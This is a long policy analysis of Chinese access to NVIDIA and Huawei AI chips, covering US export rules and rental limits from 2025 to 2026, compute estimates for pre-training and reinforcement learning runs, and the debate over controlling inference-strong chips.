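On 20,000 H20s, the run would take roughly 40 to 53 days. IFP estimated in April 2025 that about a million H20s were already in China, so the run would use about 2% of them. A cluster of that size would, however, far exceed the threshold in the supercomputer rule. At Yan and colleagues' rental prices, the H20s would cost between $34 million and $47 million, compared with $15 million for the H800s. A large technology company could afford either. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been a problem for the company, but bans on advanced chips were.

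These estimates assume that 20,000 H20s would be as efficient per chip as the fleets the two ratios come from. Yan and colleagues measured their ratio on models of up to 14 billion parameters and fleets of fewer than a hundred chips. A fleet ten times the size of DeepSeek's would spend more time combining gradients and have more breakdowns. But the H20's links are more than twice as fast as the H800's, and its slow arithmetic leaves more time to exchange data while it computes.

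Larger models can be estimated from their size. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation of models, DeepSeek states that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token, and learned from 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter for each token, pre-training took about

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The next table adds Beam and an illustrative run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about fifty times the size of V4-Pro's. It assumes that all chips calculate with 16-bit numbers and reach 35% of their peak speed, the top of Epoch AI's range for pre-training.

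| Pre-training run | Operations | 20,000 H20s | 100,000 H20s | 100,000 H200s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 37 days | 7 days | 1 day |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 108 days | 22 days | 3 days |
| Illustrative larger run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 15 years | 3 years | 167 days |

For the largest run, each H20 does 148 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 52 trillion useful operations per second, so 100,000 of them need

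5 × 10²⁶ / (52 trillion × 100,000) ≈ 97 million seconds

or about three years. A developer that trained entirely with 8-bit numbers could halve that at best. At the 18% of peak speed that Beam's chips averaged, it would nearly double. IFP assumed that H20s could reach between 40% and 90% of their peak in pre-training. At 90%, the run would still take more than a year, and Yan and colleagues' result suggests that H20s fall further below their specifications than H800s do, so such a high figure is unlikely.

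These times exclude the experiments and abandoned attempts that precede a final run. Twenty thousand H20s could pre-train V4-Pro in under four months, but even 100,000 could not finish the illustrative run before a competitor's newer models had overtaken the model being trained.

How much this matters depends on what counts as a frontier model. DeepSeek compared V4-Pro, in its strongest reasoning mode, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests, and estimated that it trailed the leading models of spring 2026 by about three to six months. The gap was wider in knowledge, and the assessment is the company's own. But if it is roughly right, a developer could come within half a year of the frontier with a pre-training run feasible on H20s. Leading the frontier would be harder, especially if competitors scale up pre-training and RL together.

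H200s would remove most of the pre-training obstacle. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a January 2026 rule would allow the sale of about 890,000 H200s and similar chips if BIS approved the licences. According to IAPS, 280,000 of them would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March. At 35% of peak speed, those 280,000 chips could complete the illustrative run in about 60 days. That result depends on the H200's arithmetic speed, which is the same as the H100's, and is a poor guide to what inference-strong chips could do.

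### What Chinese developers have disclosed

Public statements about training hardware are clearest for the H800. DeepSeek has said it trained both V3 and R1 on H800s, including R1's RL. IFP wrote that the vast majority of the chips used for these two models were H800s and H20s, but did not say how many of each there were or what the H20s were used for.

Accounts of which chips trained DeepSeek's V4 conflict. According to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), an article on the city of Hangzhou's official website, DeepSeek reported that it had verified its method of spreading experts over many chips on both NVIDIA and Huawei Ascend processors. This shows that the software works on both, but not which chips trained the model.

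Huawei went further. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which relays a Reuters report, quotes the company as confirming that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models. DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used NVIDIA chips. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the total for the two models. The training done on Huawei chips could therefore be a small share of that total.

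Some press reports went further. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train its new model, and Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek avoided the NVIDIA supply chain entirely by training V4 on them. Huawei's statement does not support either claim for both models. Before the release, an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration had told Reuters that DeepSeek trained V4 in China on NVIDIA's most advanced chips, which US rules barred it from buying. Reuters could not learn how the official knew. If the official is right, V4's quality is not evidence of what permitted chips can do.

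Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a strong model for its time, is the main candidate for a model pre-trained on H20s. Tencent described it as comparable to Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Tencent's instructions cover only fine-tuning, so they don't confirm that it used H20s for pre-training. IFP infers this from those instructions and an independent analysis of the training procedure. The inference is technically plausible. By IFP's figures, training took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which 20,000 H20s could complete in about 39 days at 35% of peak speed.

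Alibaba and Ant have been more open about using H20s in RL, since researchers from each company co-wrote one of the two mixed-fleet studies. Gao and colleagues report that thousands of agentic RL jobs used their software over nine months. Both companies' researchers have shown that they can combine H20s with other chips, but neither study links H20s to a named frontier-scale model.

### Starting from an open model

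A developer can avoid pre-training by downloading a model. DeepSeek has published V4's weights, and its report treats Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI and GLM-5.1 from Zhipu as open models of similar ability in agentic tasks. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes using a large Ascend system for full-parameter post-training of the V4 models, which adjusts all of their weights. Others can thus build on V4 without repeating pre-training, DeepSeek's largest expense, and they don't necessarily need NVIDIA chips.

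Beam's RL took at most 294,000 GPU-days on GB300s. If a GB300 is worth 2.3 H800s, based on their relative arithmetic speeds, that is about 670,000 H800-days. The table shows how long a run of that size would take on three fleets, given the formula and the 0.8 share for generation.

| Fleet | Mostly decode (*a* = 0.7) | Mostly prefill (*a* = 0.18) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20,000 H20s | 99 days | 209 days |
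| 5,700 H20s and 1,000 H800s | 134 days | 330 days |
| 5,000 H800s | 134 days | 134 days |

With decode-heavy rollouts, 6,700 chips in the mixed fleet do as much work as nearly 15,000 H20s alone. But Beam's RL consisted largely of agentic tasks, in which there was often more new input than generated text, so the right-hand column may be closer to the truth. The conversion from GB300s is also rough, because the two chips differ in more than arithmetic speed.

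V4 may suit the H20 less well as a starting model. At a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and a KV cache 10% as large. The smaller cache lets a chip hold more rollouts at once, and larger batches make arithmetic more likely to become the limit. A developer starting from V4 would have to measure *a* again.

V4's training method also requires generating more text. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and agentic tasks, using GRPO for the RL. It then combined them through on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes its own text and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to that text. H20s could generate the student's text. Computing the specialists' probabilities is better suited to faster chips, because the specialists can process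 the finished text in parallel, which is closer to prefill.

Applying RL to an open model may be the quickest way for a developer with few H800s to get a strong model. This approach leaves pre-training to the few companies that publish large models, so it depends on at least one of them having enough chips and continuing to give its models away. If the best open model is several months behind those of the leading laboratories, the developer must make up the difference through RL while the laboratories apply RL to stronger models of their own.

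### Limits that more chips don't remove

The formula counts only generation and weight updates, so it leaves out the work of building training environments. Developers need tasks that are hard enough to teach the model something, reliable checks for the results, and harder tasks as the model improves. In Chen and colleagues' run, GLM-5 already solved many problems at every attempt, and extra rollouts from H20s would have added nothing on those problems.

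Environments need their own machines. Gao and colleagues used one cluster of ordinary processors for software-engineering tasks and another for everything else. Failed starts repeatedly delayed their production run. After the team stored copies of the software images nearby, over 99.99% of environments started successfully. A competent developer can therefore solve this problem, though not by buying more AI chips. Long tasks also cause delays, and the longest took more than 40 times the average number of turns.

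Space and electricity become harder constraints when a developer uses many slow chips in place of fewer fast ones. In IFP's layout of 32 chips to a rack, 100,000 H20s fill 3,125 racks. For the same RL work, an all-H20 fleet with *V* = 0.34 uses less power than an H800 fleet only if each H20 draws less than about a third as much power as an H800. In pre-training, the threshold is 11% to 15%. A mixed fleet is easier to power because H20s generate rollouts at 0.7 times an H800's speed, so using them for rollouts saves electricity if each draws less than 70% as much power as an H800.

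## What have Washington and Beijing allowed since April 2025?

The United States halted H20 exports to China in April 2025, agreed to resume them in July, and opened a licensing route for the much more powerful H200 in January 2026. By the end of May 2026, Washington had approved sales of almost 900,000 H200s and similar chips. Beijing let only a small fraction of them into the mainland, and in November NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping them. Chinese companies could also rent NVIDIA chips abroad until November, when new US rules restricted this.

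### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. In a securities filing, NVIDIA (2025) said the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to the other countries in BIS's Country Group D:5 (those under a US arms embargo), and to companies based in any of them. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China.

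This requirement extended US controls to the memory bandwidth of finished AI chips. It would also have covered the rumoured H20E, with its faster memory. But the filing gives no formula for combining memory bandwidth with the bandwidth between chips. A chip with 3.9 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 800 GB/s between chips falls just short of the H20 on both measures, and an exporter couldn't tell from the filing whether that chip needed a licence.

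NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments in the quarter ended 27 April, but it still sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in that quarter. At about $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips, which makes IFP's estimate of a million H20s in China by April 2025 plausible.

The halt lasted about three months. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes the July reversal as an assurance to NVIDIA that it could resume shipments, and Fortune (2025) linked it to a trade truce with China. NVIDIA still needed licences, but the US government was now willing to grant them. In August, NVIDIA and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Late that month, NVIDIA said the government had not yet issued a regulation to put the payment into effect.

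By then Beijing had turned against the chip. Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA in late July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, then discouraged domestic companies from buying it. NVIDIA reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025, or roughly 4,000 chips at the earlier price. The number of H20s in China therefore probably changed little after April.

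### The January 2026 rule for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule in force since 15 January 2026, set the terms. For exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review if a chip has

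- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

DRAM is the family of memory that includes HBM. The second limit applies to all traffic between the chip and its memory, including slower memory outside the chip's package. The H200, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well within both limits. BIS's other example, AMD's MI325X, is closer to them, with a TPP of about 20,900, based on its advertised 1,307 teraFLOPS, and an advertised bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit is more than 60% above the H20's bandwidth, so it doesn't restrict chips of that kind.

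The rule also caps a company's exports of a product to China and Macau at 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, from the product's launch to the date of the application. The cap is measured in shipments in the preamble and in TPP in the rule's text, but the result is the same for identical chips. The cap rises with US sales of the product and stops rising when American customers move to newer chips.

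This creates a problem for the H20. NVIDIA designed it for China, so a limit of half its US sales is presumably close to zero. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have already been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. So an exporter could qualify for case-by-case review more easily with an H200 than with the much slower H20. The rule does not specify how BIS reviews applications under the separate H20 requirement of April 2025.

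Applicants must meet several other conditions:

- Exports may not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from chips for American users.
- A laboratory based in the United States, with no financial stake in the sale, must confirm each shipment's specifications there. It may test a sample.
- The buyer must screen its customers and keep military users out, including those who would connect remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users based in China and seven other places, or owned by companies there.
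- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

Under these conditions, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan must pass through the United States. It incurs a 25% tariff on arrival. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule.

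Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the future buyers, supplied edits to the Commerce Department's proposed conditions, according to a congressional summary of testimony by NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter (cited in The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026). According to the same summary, the department showed NVIDIA the proposed conditions in early 2026, and Teter presented the Chinese companies' position to US agencies. Whether the department adopted any of the edits is unclear.

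### What the H200 adds

Unlike the H20, the H200 is good at both generating rollouts and computing weight updates. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H800 and 43% more memory bandwidth, so it should compute updates at least as fast. If it generates rollouts between 1 and 1.43 times as fast as an H800, and generation takes 80% of RL time, each H200 is worth between 1 and 1.3 H800s. An H20 in a fleet made up only of H20s is worth about 0.34 H800s.

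The next table compares IFP's million H20s with the 890,000 H200s and similar chips that IAPS estimates the cap would allow. It counts all 890,000 as H200s. The last three rows use the values calculated earlier for fleets without other chips.

| | 1 million H20s | 890,000 H200s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Total 16-bit arithmetic speed (million teraFLOPS) | 148 | 880 |
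| Worth for RL, mostly decode (H800s) | 340,000 | 890,000–1,170,000 |
| Worth for RL, mostly prefill (H800s) | 160,000 | about 890,000 |
| Worth for pre-training (H800s) | 110,000–150,000 | about 890,000 |

H200 sales at the cap would therefore roughly double the memory bandwidth China already had in H20s, but would add six times the H20s' arithmetic capacity. A developer could use the new chips for pre-training and weight updates and still have capacity left for rollouts.

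IAPS estimates that sales at the cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. If all 890,000 chips were H200s, that projected level would equal at most about 356,000 H200s. IAPS expects an even larger gain for inference when it accounts for memory. That is hard to reconcile with the bandwidth of the H20s already in China, unless the baseline leaves most of them out. IAPS also calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. A developer could use the same chips for rollouts instead.

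Even a small delivery of H200s can make a large stock of H20s more useful, because the H200s can handle the weight updates, as H800s do in a mixed fleet. With mostly decode-heavy rollouts, adding 10,000 H200s to 57,000 H20s would raise the amount of RL work the fleet can do from about 19,000 to about 50,000 H800 equivalents. With prefill-heavy rollouts, the total would rise by little more than the work the H200s could do alone.

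### Licences, stocks and deliveries

Before a US-licensed chip can go to a Chinese data centre, the buyer also needs Beijing's permission to import it. The published chip counts refer to different stages of this process.

The highest figures are for US approvals. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports, from records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that Washington approved the sale of about 880,000 chips, including H200s and MI325Xs, to Chinese buyers. According to The Straits Times, the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. The total nearly equals IAPS's estimate of the cap, so if that estimate is right, Washington approved almost as many chips as its rule could allow.

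Far fewer chips were delivered than approved. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, also reported that more companies had licences but few had chips.

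In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing was granting import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. At that level, each company had brought in about a tenth of what Washington would let it buy.

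Many of the remaining chips went to Hong Kong, which US rules treat as part of China but Beijing treats separately for these imports. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run them. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 by then. Known deliveries to the mainland therefore total tens of thousands of chips, out of hundreds of thousands that had left the United States.

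NVIDIA's accounts seem inconsistent with the Hong Kong figure of 600,000 H200s. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter ended 25 October. Even at the H20's price of $12,000, 600,000 H200s would have cost $7.2 billion, and an H200 presumably costs more. Sales in previous quarters are unlikely to explain the difference, since Kessler described earlier shipments as very small. NVIDIA may not have booked sales for chips that customers could not yet use, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

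Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) warns against counting all of the $2.4 billion as H200 revenue, because NVIDIA gave no breakdown. But Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, told CNBC that the licensed sales were all H200s, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. At $12,000 or more per chip, the quarter's sales would be at most 200,000 H200s.

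On 17 November Kress told investors that NVIDIA was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, but gave no reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said China had already refused most deliveries. The company itself decided to halt shipments, and the January rule still allows it to apply for licences.

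Smuggled chips add an unknown number to these totals. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars to China, an alleged scheme comparable in value to a quarter of licensed H200 sales. In December, after NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang testified behind closed doors, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had acknowledged that some chips had been diverted to China. Jagran Josh's *Nvidia Chips Row* notes that he did not say how many. Reuters reported that a Chinese university that was on a US export blacklist and had close military ties bought H200s in October.

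### Huawei chips and workstation cards

Beijing restricts imports partly to create demand for domestic chips. The CadenceRL experiments showed that those chips can generate rollouts, but their memory is a weak point. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a memory bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s, so it would take about 1.3 million 910Cs to match the total bandwidth of 890,000 H200s. Each 910C also needs HBM. According to IFP, Huawei stockpiled a year's supply before the US control of December 2024. That stock would have run out around the beginning of 2026, unless Huawei found other sources or used it more slowly.

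Huawei responded by developing its own HBM. In September 2025 it announced two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 950. One, for prefill, would have 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the other, for decode and training, would have 4 TB/s, the same as the H20. Huawei planned to release the 4 TB/s version at the end of 2026. If it can produce that chip in large numbers, Chinese developers will have a domestic source of decode capacity comparable to the H20. HBM is difficult to manufacture, so the announcement is not evidence that it can.

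BIS has also tried to discourage the use of Huawei's Ascend chips, warning in May 2025 that using them anywhere in the world "risks violating" US export rules (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The warning evidently did not stop DeepSeek, since Huawei later confirmed that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of V4-Flash's training.

Chinese developers can also buy NVIDIA's workstation cards, which are sold for design, graphics and smaller AI tasks. These cards use slower memory than HBM and connect through ordinary expansion slots, which makes it harder to divide a large model among several of them. They are better suited to rollouts from small models. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that both compliant cards and rented chips were running short by November 2026. Kress told CNBC that China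 accounted for about 10% of NVIDIA's shipments, but that share includes products for gaming and cars, so it is a poor guide to how much rollout capacity the cards provide.

### Chips rented abroad

A company can rent chips abroad that it cannot legally import. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in South-East Asia. BIS had long advised that its export regulations did not cover computing capacity provided as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Its May 2025 guidance added only a warning about training models for Chinese companies when the work could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

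The rental market was large. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that operates data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of NVIDIA chips over two years. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which it denies. The investment bank Jefferies estimated the new rental restrictions could reduce NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. NVIDIA expected no effect, because other customers were waiting for the chips. If Jefferies is roughly right, Chinese demand for computing power abroad was several times licensed H200 sales, even at $2.4 billion a quarter.

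NVIDIA acted before the government did. By 9 November it had imposed a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on its overseas rental partners, according to Downing. A partner with Johor's customer mix would have had to cut its Chinese business by about a quarter or find many more non-Chinese customers.

BIS released its own restrictions on 16 November as an interim final rule, which is binding while the agency collects comments. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes two main controls:

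- Anywhere in the world, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre gives a company based in China, or in another D:5 country or Macau, access to more than 12 million TPP in total.
- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is an American company and the supplier reports the sale.

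Accounts differ on when the rule took effect. TechSpot wrote on 18 November that it was already in force, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it would take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November, and HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* confirms the later date. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

Chinese companies tried to secure capacity abroad before the rule arrived, according to Reuters reporting in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Signing early gives them limited protection, because data centres already providing such access need a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, to continue.

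The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s or H200s. With that much computing power, an RL run like Beam's, which would take about 670,000 H800-days, would last almost two and a half years. A developer might divide its rollouts among several data centres to stay below the threshold at each one. The rule addresses this by adding together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. That is stricter than the supercomputer rule, which does not count computers connected over long distances. But an exporter still has to find out that the sites are linked.

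The rule has a gap for inference-strong chips because it covers chips in entry 3A090, and the H20's TPP is too low for that entry. As the National Law Review describes the rule, a data centre outside China with a non-Chinese owner could therefore rent any number of H20s to a Chinese developer without triggering the new control. Even if H20s counted towards the threshold, it would allow 5,067 of them, with 5.6 times the combined memory bandwidth of 758 H200s.

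The legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule departs from BIS's earlier guidance on computing services, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. NVIDIA said on 30 November that it would apply the rule worldwide and that it supported making it law. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*, the company also announced that specialist cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets the Commerce Department audit the identity and location of their chips. A chip's location does not show who is using it remotely, so the rental limit still depends on cloud companies checking their customers.

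China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the rental rule without naming any. The same week, Trump suggested the United States could allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once those chips were no longer the most advanced.

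## Should chips that are good at inference be controlled?

Whether to control chips that are good at inference depends less on RL than on how much of China's AI the United States wants to restrict. The case for controlling chips like the H20 is modest if the aim is only to stop Chinese developers training the most advanced models, and much stronger if the aim is to limit how much AI China can run. Most people who argued about the H20 in 2025 focused on deployment, military use or market share, and gave RL a sentence at most. Later events count against the claim that sales would keep China dependent on NVIDIA, but they are poor evidence on the harm sales would have done, because NVIDIA sold so few H20s after April 2025.

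### Inference as an input to capability

IFP and Somala argued in spring 2025 that the export rules relied on an outdated division between training a model and running it. IFP said developers were generating text to produce synthetic training data, carry out RL, and let finished models reason longer before answering. A chip that generates text well therefore adds to AI capabilities even if it is poor at pre-training.

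Somala described how such gains could compound. A reasoning model writes good solutions, the developer trains a base model on them, and the improved base model becomes the starting point for a better reasoning model. He also expected AI systems to carry out AI research, and more inference capacity would let a developer run more of them in parallel. One reason he gave for acting early is that a ban would take effect slowly. An older chip might still deliver 60% to 70% of a current chip's inference performance, so chips sold before the ban would stay useful for years.

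Some of this weakens the case for a ban. If older chips keep their value, China could use its A800s and H800s for much of what it would do with H20s. Somala also calculated that a 30-fold efficiency advantage would outweigh a 15-fold hardware disadvantage and let China run twice as much inference as the United States. The efficiency figure comes from extrapolating a cost comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had published its methods, so American developers could copy them and the advantage was unlikely to last.

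The best reply to IFP and Somala is Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, which reconstructs the argument for selling the chip without fully endorsing it. Leicht accepts that H20s can improve an existing model, including through RL. On this argument, though, the H20 is still a chip for deployment, because if a country can import only H20s, "they don't have the silicon to build a competitive frontier model".

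The earlier estimates partly support each side of this technical disagreement. Leicht is right about pre-training runs far larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, which would take years even on 100,000 H20s. He is probably wrong about V4-Pro itself. DeepSeek estimates that the model is near the frontier, and 20,000 H20s could pre-train it in a few months. Chinese developers were also never limited to H20s, so they could use other chips for the work that H20s do badly.

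However, the RL argument for controls is weakened by the number of chips China already had. About 20,000 H20s could complete an RL run the size of Beam's in three to seven months, and China had roughly a million, fifty times as many, when the United States halted sales. Another million would have let more companies attempt such runs, or a few companies attempt much larger ones. But the April 2025 ban came too late to keep a well-funded Chinese developer from doing RL at Beam's scale. The case for withholding the second million therefore has to rest mainly on limiting how much AI work China as a whole can do.

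### Total compute

Heim made that case in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He compared chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or sell them in volume. China could likewise devote enough chips to a few flagship models to match American ones, but it would still have too few to support many leading laboratories, run many experiments at once and deploy AI across its economy. Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, and he advised policymakers not to treat this as a failure of the controls.

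The size of the American advantage is uncertain even in his own commentary. The text puts it at roughly ten to one, but the accompanying chart gives the United States 77% and China 12%, a ratio of about six to one. Total compute also depends on how H20s are measured. A million of them equal about 150,000 H100s by arithmetic speed and about 1.2 million by memory bandwidth.

Heim applied the argument to Huawei on ChinaTalk in August 2025. President Trump had called the H20 obsolete and said Huawei already had a similar chip. Heim answered that quantity mattered more than quality. American officials expected Huawei to make about 200,000 Ascend chips that year, while NVIDIA might sell a million H20s.

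This point is strong for generating text, because even if all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, Huawei's best at the time, the H20s would have more than six times their combined memory bandwidth. It is much weaker for training. RAND treats 300,000 910Cs as roughly equivalent to 100,000 B200s, newer NVIDIA chips with about 2,250 teraFLOPS each. That implies about 750 teraFLOPS per 910C, so 200,000 of them would have about as much arithmetic speed as the million H20s.

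Leicht objected mainly to the policy's aim of limiting China's total compute. Both governments expect AI to drive economic growth, so he argued that Beijing would see such a limit as a limit on China's growth. In his account, earlier controls targeted only frontier development, and China adapted by planning to spread AI throughout its economy, which takes a lot of inference but few training chips. A ban on inference chips could persuade Beijing that this plan was no longer safe. He thought it might respond by sabotaging American AI projects, starting a state-run development programme, imposing new limits on raw materials, or speeding up its plans against Taiwan. He thought the existing, mostly commercial competition favoured the United States and saw a case for not disturbing it.

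That account of the earlier policy is only partly right, because BIS's stated reasons in 2022 covered using AI as well as training it. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, also doubted the link to Taiwan. He argued that a Chinese leader deciding whether to go to war would consider the army's reliability, politics in Taipei and the likely American response long before chip supplies. His argument doesn't cover lesser measures, such as restrictions on minerals, which would harm Beijing far less than a war.

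RL matters more to this part of the dispute than either man's argument suggests. If H20s generate rollouts for frontier models, the United States could restrict them while aiming only at frontier development. But the same chips also serve customers, so a ban justified by RL would reduce deployment just as much as one meant to slow China's economy, and Beijing could not verify the motive.

Heim and Leicht also disagree about how much the next few years matter, which better measurements of the H20 would not settle. Heim said that if AI did not become decisive within four or five years, H20 sales would hardly matter, because far better chips would have replaced the H20 by then. He wanted to guard against the possibility that AI would become decisive in that time. Leicht agreed that the sales would matter for only a few years, until Chinese production caught up, but he tended to think that current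 deployment was not very valuable.

Heim suggested renting chips to Chinese companies instead of selling them. The Chinese companies would get the computing power, American companies would still earn money, and a provider could cut off a customer with military links. Leicht liked the idea but thought China would not want its economy to depend on data centres that a foreign government could switch off. The United States restricted such rentals in November 2026, which showed that Leicht's concern was reasonable.

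### Military use and the supply of chips

On 28 July 2025, twenty people, including former national security officials, think-tank analysts and an investor, asked the Commerce Secretary to keep the H20 ban. Their *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), repeats the claim that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference. The letter takes this claim from IFP, and Tim Fist, one of IFP's authors, also signed the letter, so it is not independent support for the claim.

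The signatories expected the Chinese military to use H20s for autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions. According to The Decoder, a news site covering AI, NVIDIA called the letter "misguided" and said the H20 would not enhance anyone's military capabilities. That denial is hard to defend, because nothing in a general-purpose chip prevents military use, and IAPS later concluded that sellers can't feasibly control who uses exported chips or for what.

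Large H20 sales would not necessarily make much difference to the Chinese military. If it needs a few thousand chips, it could get them from Huawei or smugglers, or use H20s already in China. A ban on large commercial orders would probably affect the military mainly by slowing the companies whose models it uses. The military argument for controls therefore depends partly on the arguments about frontier capability and total compute.

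The letter and IFP also argued that H20s take memory and packaging capacity away from chips for American buyers. This is persuasive while NVIDIA can sell everything it makes, but only for chips not yet built, because blocking sales of H20s already in stock could not recover the capacity used to make them. Later, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly stored in Hong Kong, an outcome that neither side wanted. They had used up manufacturing capacity without helping developers in either country.

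### Keeping China on NVIDIA's software

The main commercial argument for allowing sales is that they keep developers using CUDA, the programming platform for NVIDIA's chips. Developers who write software for CUDA have to adapt it before it runs well on Huawei's chips, so they have a reason to keep buying from NVIDIA. Huawei then has fewer customers, less revenue and fewer outside programmers improving its software.

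*Don't Surrender China's AI Market* (Ginn, 2025) compared an NVIDIA chip to a games console, whose buyer doesn't own the platform, and argued that Chinese programmers who use American chips strengthen American software. Ginn runs Hydra Host, a data-centre services company, so he, like NVIDIA, had a commercial interest in the AI chip market. Xataka On's *The U.S. Decided to Veto Advanced AI Chips in China* reported that Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years and that export controls had spurred its Chinese rivals.

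David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the same case within the administration. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis of chip controls, explains the administration's reasoning. Under a fixed performance limit, Huawei gains the whole Chinese market as soon as its chips exceed that limit. The logical alternative is a sliding scale, on which the United States permits better chips as Huawei's improve. This argument applies to any chip that Huawei can nearly match, whether or not the chip is good at inference.

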